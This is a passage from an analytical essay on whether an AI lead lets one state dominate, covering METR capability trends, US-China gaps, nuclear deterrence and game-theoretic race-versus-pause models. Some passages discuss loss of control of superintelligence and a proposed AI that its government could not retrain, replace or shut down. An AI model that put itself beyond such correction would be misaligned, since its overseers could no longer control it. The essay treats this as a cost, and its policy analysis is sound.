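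Guaranteeing every country's sovereignty doesn't solve this, since it also protects local dictators from outside intervention. Matolcsi would therefore give everyone the right to leave their country and have robots build pleasant cities for refugees. He would also allow the removal of a few minor dictators if the whole UN Security Council agreed. These measures would help people escape a bad local government, but nobody could emigrate from the power that enforced them.

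A fixed date has the same weakness if the ruler decides whether to honor it. The peacekeeping AI could be built to enforce the date even against the ruler. Its designers would then have to judge, perhaps a century ahead, when people would be ready. They would also have to make the AI refuse a delay that the ruler wanted for selfish reasons but allow one if the ruler was right that the next system wasn't safe.

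## Does a lead in AI turn into dominance?

Matolcsi expects one power to prevail eventually, and the plans for going first assume that being ahead is a large advantage. A lead in AI models produces a unipolar outcome only if it grows or at least persists as AI improves, it gives the leader military or economic superiority over everyone else, and that superiority lasts. None of these conditions guarantees the next. A company could be years ahead in AI while its country's rivals still had nuclear missiles, and a country could gain superiority and then lose it, as the United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949.

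### How quickly AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now manage up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

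METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect estimates of what AI can do more than estimates of who is ahead, because it would probably shift every model's horizon in the same direction.

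The progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI similarly found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the measures showing faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are easy to train on because a computer can check answers automatically, which it can't do in military strategy or diplomacy.

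Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does at work. He compared them with data OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark trend implied tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data did and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics told Naam that some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible, which would make an 80% success rate an unfair standard. Even so, gaps this large are a good reason not to assume that a company can safely hand a 27-hour job to AI.

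### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A lead could grow by itself if better AI helped its owner build the next AI faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure this inside a leading company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI is probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

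Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tom Davidson breaks the process into a loop. More capable AI supplies more research labor, the extra labor increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he considers how strong each part now looks:

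- *From capability to labor.* Recently, a moderate gain in capability produced a large gain in useful research labor. Davidson now thinks this part is much stronger than he used to.
- *From labor to total effort.* Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra labor may eventually have nothing to run. A doubling of speed without a matching jump in chips rules out the most pessimistic views, but computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs.
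- *From effort to capability.* Some recent progress came easily, for instance from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Davidson thinks this part is a little stronger than he had assumed.

The strength of the whole loop determines whether gains fade or keep growing. Suppose, as a simplification, that an initial gain of 1 unit leads to a further gain of 0.6, which leads to 0.36, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero and add up to 2.5 units. If each gain were instead 1.1 times the one before, they would keep growing until the developer ran short of something else. Davidson thinks the real loop "could go either way". Even if it fades, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

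Naam reports that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI, with an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. AI could still be speeding up research, since help with many short tasks can save researchers a lot of time.

### What OpenAI's training data adds

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before developers train it to follow instructions or solve problems. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own unreleased code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

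If AI caused this, it would be strong evidence for a self-reinforcing lead. But gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and a company executive described the model released around the time of the change as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI was catching up to where it should already have been, so we shouldn't expect the same jump every year. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of OpenAI's measurement method, though Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

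Loss also leaves out everything a model learns later. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has published its own loss curve, but companies use different test data and split text into different units, so nobody can yet compare their losses to find out who is ahead.

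The broader capability indices don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use a long written answer, which loss doesn't capture. For now, the loss data is decent evidence that pretraining has improved quickly at OpenAI, but weak evidence about why.

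### When faster progress widens a lead

If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a developer's AI can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can with a three-month lead (2<sup>3/3.6</sup>), and about 10 times as long with a twelve-month lead (2<sup>12/3.6</sup>).

Now suppose the developer with the three-month lead builds an AI that doubles its research speed. The rival needs three months to build the same AI, and in that time the leader makes what would have been six months of progress at the old pace. The gap in ability has then grown, and the leader's AI can do tasks about 3.2 times as long as the rival's can. But the rival's research also runs twice as fast from then on, so it will reach the leader's current position in three months, which is the same lag as before.

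The result is very different if the rival can't get the same speed-up, perhaps because it has too few chips. After a year, the leader would be 15 months' worth of progress ahead, and its tasks would be about 18 times as long as the rival's. Fast, self-reinforcing progress therefore makes a lead of a given length worth more, but the lead gets longer only if the progress is *concentrated*, meaning the leader benefits and its rivals don't.

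Recent results suggest that progress among American companies isn't very concentrated. Anthropic's pace may have doubled since October 2025, yet it hasn't pulled far ahead of its competitors, so they have presumably sped up too. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's capability index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The following month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

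### The gap between the United States and China

Chinese models have been catching up on benchmarks. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that they trailed American models by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

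A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of several months. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the 3% gap applied to that index, it would be about five points, or roughly four and a half months of progress. Other evidence suggests a somewhat longer lag in cybersecurity, which has military uses. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and Mantell and Stewart report that the best one is about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models were six or seven months earlier.

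The difference in hardware is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. If both countries had equally good models and used only the chips on their own territory, the United States could run about seven times as much AI. Its advantage may therefore come more from the number of copies it can run than from the quality of its best model.

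Public models may also be a poor guide to how capable companies' internal models are. OpenAI's data includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz notes that the gap is visible on the graph. A company could therefore be ahead of its competitors even if its public models are only level with theirs.

### Why a tenfold lead isn't tenfold power

If a job takes an hour, a model that can do 20-hour tasks isn't ten times as useful as one that can do two-hour tasks. Equal ratios of task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

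Power also depends on things that no model benchmark measures, including factories, weapons, energy, and whether soldiers and businesses use the AI. A second-best model may be good enough to do serious damage. In Epoch's tests, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security patches that hadn't yet reached users.

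Rivals can also shorten a lead without matching the leader's research, by reading its papers, hiring its staff, training their models on its models' answers or stealing the finished weights. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The companies evidently believe that even fairly general information helps competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

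Following a leader in AI also gets cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. But a thief who copies a model still needs chips to run it, and chips are harder to copy. Trade data suggests that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, which is very little compared with American spending on data centers.

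### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Even a long lead in AI doesn't let one nuclear power give orders to another while each can destroy the other's cities. People who expect military dominance therefore tend to argue that AI would remove the rival's ability to retaliate. It might find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that the leader could destroy them all at once, or it might design a missile defense that lets nothing through.

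A disarming strike would need several things to go right together. The attacker would have to locate every submarine, mobile launcher, silo and bomber, and track the ones that move. It would have to destroy nearly all of them, including submarines at sea, before the enemy could launch. It could try to cut commanders off from their weapons, but the enemy may have backup links, or officers with orders to fire if contact is lost. The attacker's defenses would then have to stop any weapons that survived, including low-flying cruise missiles or a bomb hidden on a ship. And the attacker would need to be confident that all of this would work the first time.

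If the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 13% (0.99<sup>200</sup>). Adding a missile defense that stops 90% of the surviving weapons raises the chance that nothing gets through to about 82%. The attacker would still run a roughly one-in-five risk of losing at least one city. In practice the failures wouldn't be independent, because one missed submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

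The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to meet these conditions. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He stresses that the task is enormously complex and that nobody can test it realistically. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, random movements, computers with no outside connection and other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages couldn't safely invade a nuclear peer.

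Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge what a superintelligence could do, and compare such speculation to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They reply to Fearon that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. This is a fair warning against certainty, but a superintelligent planner would still have to build the sensors, interceptors and weapons, which takes time and is visible from outside. A rival a few months behind would also have powerful AI, and could use it to hide its own submarines better. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest when the lead is short and weakest when one side has superintelligence for years while the other has nothing similar.

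Fearon worries more about AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons or undermine a society from within. This would spread destructive power, but it could still lead to a unipolar outcome if frightened governments accepted a single authority to control it.

### Wrong beliefs about a disarming strike

Governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that a country might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was actually impossible. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear weapons. The leader could also attack because it overestimated its own AI. In either case, the lead would cause a nuclear war and quite possibly leave no dominant power.

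The contributors disagree about whether slower progress would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows how capable anyone else's AI is, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed causes accidents and conflict, because competitors cut corners. Kreps's case depends heavily on openness, because if companies keep their best models and most important evidence secret, other governments have less time to find out what is going on in a faster race.

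### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone. If AI made its economy grow much faster than everyone else's, other countries could keep their territory and still end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth. Forethought, a research organization, imagines the United States producing 99% of world output.

The United States now produces roughly a quarter of world output. If its economy doubled every year while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, its share would reach 99% in about eight and a half years. If the rest of the world grew by 50% a year because it used much of the same technology, this would take about 20 years, and if it grew by 90% a year, more than a century. If every economy grew at the same rate, however fast, each country's share would stay the same. The result depends far more on how widely AI spreads than on how fast the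 leading economy grows.

Forethought's scenario assumes that American companies develop superintelligence, run it in American data centers and remain under American law. It also requires most of the gains to stay in the United States, which may not happen. AI needs factories, physical labor, expert knowledge and established suppliers to produce much of value, and most of these are in other countries. Companies that invent a general-purpose technology often capture only a small part of its benefits, especially if they have to compete on price. Other countries might therefore stay economically important as long as they have access to the best AI. This argument weakens if the leader can build its own robots and factories quickly enough to stop needing anyone else's.

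Forethought focuses mainly on middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European countries. It expects the leader to leave them far behind by default, but they have some bargaining power while the race is still close. The United States needs their chips, equipment and support to beat China. In return, they could demand access to the best AI and threaten to supply China if the United States refuses. They could also host data centers, invest in AI companies or ask for switches that would let them disable American data centers if the United States broke its side of the bargain. These threats work best early, because a country that has outgrown everyone else needs allies less.

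As a fallback, middle powers could ask the United States to build a superintelligence that refuses to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Their citizens could then be rich and free even if their countries were relatively poor. But the promise would be binding only if the United States couldn't retrain the system, replace it or destroy the computers it ran on. Forethought admits that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI. Checking the promise would be like predicting whether the American government or its AI would win a civil war.

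CFR is less hopeful about middle powers. It expects them never to catch up if developing AI continues to take huge amounts of money and computing power and the best models can rapidly improve themselves. It also questions whether the winner would be a state. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government planned to spend about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025. A company with superintelligence might be able to cut off weaker states or launch its own cyberattacks.

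Economic dominance wouldn't necessarily be a unipolar outcome. If Fearon is right, a country with 99% of world output still couldn't safely invade one with a few hundred nuclear weapons. But it could decide almost everything that happened outside the nuclear state's borders, including how AI developed and who settled space. A small nuclear state might then be able to protect itself but have no real say in the future.

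### What would make superiority last

A leader has to turn its AI into a lasting advantage before its rivals catch up. If it is six months ahead and needs three years to build a missile defense, the rivals will have comparable AI long before the defense is ready. A six-month lead is enough only if it is growing, or if AI speeds up construction as much as it speeds up research.

Control of chips could preserve a lead, since China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply, according to Stewart. Automated factories would also help, because the leader would no longer depend on allies and workers. A leader that managed to disarm its rivals would be the most secure. Theft, smuggling and falling prices erode a lead. A ceiling on what AI can do would erode it too. If progress slowed sharply near that ceiling, the leader would spend years making small improvements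 while everyone else reached nearly the same level.

| What to watch | In a passing lead | In a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| Time rivals need to match the best model | Steady or shrinking | Growing with each generation |
| Rivals' progress after the leader stops publishing and tightens security | Continues at about the same pace | Slows sharply |
| The leader's research speed when its supply of chips is fixed | Levels off | Keeps accelerating |
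| Economic growth | Rises in many countries | Rises mainly in one |
| The leader's need for foreign chips, factories and workers | Remains | Disappears |
| Rivals' submarines and mobile missiles | Still hard to find | Tracked continuously, with working defenses against any that survive |

A lead could be decisive without showing every sign in the last column, but no single sign would be enough. For example, rivals might take longer to match each new model but still have nuclear weapons that the leader couldn't find. The evidence from late 2026 mostly fits a passing lead, at least among publicly released models. The strongest evidence against this is the apparent doubling of Anthropic's research speed, which would favor dominance only if its competitors couldn't do the same.

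Some of these signs would be visible much sooner than others. Satellites can see new factories and power plants, and a network for tracking submarines would take years to build. But a company whose research suddenly accelerated could hide it for months by releasing only its older models. Other governments might learn of such a lead only after it had begun to grow, although a spy could also steal this kind of lead on a few disks.

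## Would rival states slow down together and keep their word?

Governments have to decide whether to race for a lead in AI before anyone knows whether a lead would become dominance. The United States and China will slow down together only if both prefer that to racing and each believes the other will keep its promise, even after elections, changes of leadership and technical breakthroughs.

Many people think neither government would want to stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner, who calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by getting there first. The post also quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argues that building a superintelligence, unlike building nuclear weapons, is the same act as using it, so a country that held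 back would have nothing to retaliate with.

### A race in numbers

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a made-up game, two states each decide once, at the same time, whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 60. If one or both race, there is a probability *p* of catastrophe, which leaves both with 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 10. A state that races alone wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 55 on average if there is no catastrophe.

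| One state's choice | Its payoff if the rival pauses | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 60 | 10 × (1 − *p*) |
| Race | 100 × (1 − *p*) | 55 × (1 − *p*) |

If *p* is 20%, a state whose rival pauses gets 80 by racing and 60 by pausing. If the rival races, the state gets 44 by racing and 8 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 44, although both would prefer the 60 from a joint pause. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust doesn't solve it, because each state would break the agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

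If *p* is 50%, racing against a rival that pauses is worth only 50, so a state that trusts its rival should pause too. But if the rival races, racing is still better, by 27.5 to 5. Joint pausing and joint racing are now both *stable*, meaning neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or coordination game. The game takes this form once *p* passes 0.4, where racing alone is worth 60.

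Above that point, the higher the risk, the less a state needs to trust its rival. At a risk of 45%, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 83% likely to pause. At 50% the figure is 69%, and at 80% it is 18%. A government that has only just become worried enough to want a deal therefore needs a lot of reassurance that its rival will pause too.

The payoff for losing doesn't affect the 40% threshold, but it does affect how much trust a state needs. If the winner treated the loser well, so that losing was worth 40 instead of 10, the trust needed at a 50% risk would fall from 69% to 60%.

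### How bad is a catastrophe?

The example values a catastrophe at 0, only slightly worse than losing, which is rather mild. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a similar game but measures outcomes against a world where nobody builds superintelligence. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause becomes stable once the risk passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Ash thinks deterrence would work only if the risk were "well north of 50%", but in this game the threshold is that high only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

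A commenter on the post points out that leaders may not weigh things this way. A president or chief executive who expects to die of old age might hope superintelligence would prevent it, and so accept a risk most citizens wouldn't.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, the cost of a disaster has no effect on whether a state deploys its AI, because waiting doesn't make the disaster less likely. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting keeps the peace, so states have more reason to wait when a war would be more destructive.

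The payoff table shows when this is right. If the rival will race anyway, a state faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it races or pauses, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't change its choice. If the rival will pause, racing creates a risk that wouldn't otherwise exist, and how bad the catastrophe would be matters a great deal. Convincing a government that superintelligence could kill everyone may therefore achieve little unless the government also believes its rival might pause.

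*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) likewise calls the race a "trust dilemma". The belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage makes racing attractive, the paper argues, but also implies a high risk of war and loss of control.

### When the prize and the risk grow together

More capable AI would probably be both more valuable to the winner and more dangerous. With a joint pause still worth 60, several combinations are possible:

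| Prize for winning | Risk of catastrophe | Value of racing while the rival pauses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% | 72 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 | 30% | 70 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 150 | 50% | 75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 150 | 65% | 52.5 | Trust decides |
| 300 | 65% | 105 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Growing danger doesn't necessarily make a deal easier. Between the second row and the last, the risk more than doubles, but the prize triples, so the temptation to race increases too. The larger prize also raises the level of risk above which a joint pause is stable, from 40% when the prize is 100 to 80% when it is 300.

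Governments could also make the pause more attractive. If safe uses of existing AI raised the pause's value from 60 to 110, even the last row would become a question of trust. This is an argument for slowdowns like Plan A, which allow a lot of economic growth, over a strict halt, but only if the AI that produces the growth doesn't add much to the danger.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds the same switch between a prisoner's dilemma and stable joint caution in a model where a cautious country still has some chance of finishing first. The outcome depends on whether the shared harm from a reckless race exceeds a country's gain from accelerating, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If accelerating raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%,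 and first place is worth 80 more than second, the gain is 16. Joint caution is then stable if the shared harm is above 16, and the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if it is below.

### Four strategic worlds

So far the rivals have been equal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one of them to be ahead. Their model has four main variables:

- The *capability gap* is how far the front-runner leads the laggard.
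- The *winner's advantage*, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. It can be greater than 1.
- *Technological uncertainty*, σ, describes how unpredictable the race is. When it is low, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

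A state that pauses takes full precautions and runs no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races moves faster but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Each state therefore has two thresholds. It will pause alongside a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−0.15/σ</sup>) × *R* − 1,

and it will pause even if the rival races if

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (e<sup>0.15/σ</sup> − 1) × *R* − 1.

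Here *R* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A laggard faces a large *R*, so a catastrophe has to look worse to the laggard than to the front-runner before it will stop. For two equal states, *R* is one half, and the formulas give these values of *C*:

| Assumptions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
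| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The thresholds define four worlds, including the three described here. In *Preemption*, both states race because they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. In *Trust*, both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. In *Safe Harmony*, they fear a catastrophe so much that both pause. With equal states and the assumptions in the first row, *Preemption* applies when *C* is below 1.6, *Trust* when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and *Safe Harmony* when it is above 8.9.

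In *Subversion*, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. This requires a substantial gap in capability. In the model, racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability. With a lead of 0.2, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, but a 38% chance if it races while the front-runner pauses. If *C* is 2, the front-runner will pause and the laggard will race, whatever the other does. This is a problem for the plan of using a lead to work on safety, because the leader's caution makes it worthwhile for the laggard to take risks.

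In this model, states that both "pause" still race, but carefully, and one of them wins safely. MIRI, by contrast, proposes a halt. With a winner's advantage of 1, the loser loses everything, so even a successful agreement to pause would end in a unipolar outcome.

A lone pause is also more useful here than in the simple example. Only the winner's precautions matter, so a state that pauses may still win and prevent the catastrophe. A state that fears catastrophe enough will therefore pause even if its rival races. *Safe Harmony* would be much harder to reach if the first careless attempt could cause a catastrophe no matter who was ahead.

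### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers, not by measuring what racing does. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%.

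Roussel and colleagues call 15% an "evidence-based estimate", which seems fair as long as nobody treats it as precise. But the surveys covered the danger from AI in general, while the figure in the model should be the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. If careful development were also risky, that extra danger would be less than 15 percentage points.

In the model, a state that takes twice the risk also gains twice as much speed. As a result, with equal states, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, raising the risk to 30% lowers the threshold for pausing together from 1.6 to about 0.6 but raises the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to about 21. A more dangerous race therefore gives states more reason to pause together but less reason to pause alone, so more depends on whether they trust each other.

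In the simple payoff example, a 15% risk of catastrophe would leave both states in a prisoner's dilemma. The example gives catastrophe a payoff of 0, and a joint pause would become stable only if that payoff were below −167.

Roussel and colleagues admit that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but they think it is growing as more people worry about losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This shows that concern has spread, though it says little about how Chinese leaders or the present American administration compare a catastrophe with losing to a rival. (Two of the paper's authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.)

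### Can rivals know too much?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which each team, here a state, chooses how many precautions to take. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner took 70% of the possible precautions, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team's *enmity* ranges from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

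If two teams have maximum enmity, and differences in capability matter about as much as differences in caution, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows how capable either one is. It rises to 67% when both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A team without that information can't tell whether cutting precautions would help. With five teams and no information, the chance of disaster is 80%.

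Enmity matters even more. Halving the enmity between the two teams lowers the risk from 50% to zero if they know nothing, and from 67% to about 42% if they know everything. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Merging usually reduces the risk, but merging all the teams would put the most powerful AI under one authority, which could produce a unipolar outcome.

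This result complicates agreements, because governments need to know whether their rivals have stopped but may behave worse if they also learn how close the race is. Inspectors might therefore try to confirm that a training run has ended without revealing how good each country's best model is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can damage trust, and their model leaves out the possibility that a state will race because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead.

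### Why the next round may never come

Rivals often cooperate because they will meet again. A country that cheats on a trade deal this year can expect retaliation next year. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, might arrive in any of them. Each country can punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating in every later round. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so a country that cheats shortly before then may never be punished.

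Cooperation therefore becomes harder as the breakthrough approaches, and an agreement that works well for years could fail shortly before it is most needed. Suppose accelerating offers a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives in the current round. If the chance of that is 10%, careful development has to yield about 0.7 more per round than acceleration to keep a country cautious without the threat of punishment. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 6 more.

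Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do the prospect of AI-designed "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others.

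All these models treat a state as a single player with fixed preferences. Roussel and colleagues note that American politicians also compete in a four-year election cycle, which may lead them to choose policies that harm the country in the long run. The researchers also expect that a moratorium would be harder to sustain with more states.

### Are the two countries racing already?

Rendall and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to the moratorium model's without using a formal game. They argue that an AI race carries three risks: a country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. The agreement between the two papers isn't fully independent, because the philosopher Leonard Dung co-wrote both.

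The danger of war also affects the payoffs, because it adds to the risk that a race ends in disaster. In the simple example, a 35% risk of an AI catastrophe isn't quite enough to make a joint pause stable. Adding a separate 10% risk of a ruinous war raises the total to about 41%, which is just enough. A government could therefore have good reason to accept a slowdown even if it thought the AI risk alone was too small to justify one.

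Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, and they don't think the United States is racing consistently. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and the American government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from looser regulation. If trust decides the outcome, a false belief that the other side is racing can be enough to start a race.

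Countries could share AI safety research without a treaty, since none of them wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent people from using nuclear weapons without authorization. Rendall and colleagues think sharing would also signal cooperative intentions, but that seems doubtful, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would have the same reason to prevent them from building a rogue AI. Sharing would still make everyone safer, but China wouldn't learn much from it about what the United States would do with a decisive lead.

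### Why agreement is not enough

A *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would hurt whoever made it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make an especially difficult one, a promise not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. A deal to slow down may depend on this separate promise, because a government that expects to be conquered if the deal fails has a strong reason to cheat first or take preventive action.

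American companies, not the military, are building the most advanced systems, but this may not reassure rival states. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest therefore direct most of their proposals at the government.

They identify two reasons why rivals might not believe an American promise. The *power-shift problem* is that the United States could become so powerful that today's incentives no longer matter. Losing a trillion dollars would be painful for a $30 trillion economy. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same loss would be about 0.03% of a year's output.

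The *type-shift problem* is that a government's intentions can change. New leaders may be more aggressive, and current leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from preventive war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm the rival would suffer from the war divided by the harm it would suffer from being conquered. If war would do the rival 20 units of harm and conquest 100, it can tolerate up to a 20% chance that a restrained American government turns aggressive.

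A promise to slow down has the same weaknesses. A breakthrough might double the prize for racing, or a new president might think the risk of catastrophe is 20% when the previous one thought it was 50%. Either change could turn a stable agreement back into a prisoner's dilemma.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can try to make its promise believable by accepting a loss. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of *costly signal* by when the government takes the loss and whether its later behavior affects the amount. We can compare them using an example in which an aggressive government would gain 100 by attacking a rival.

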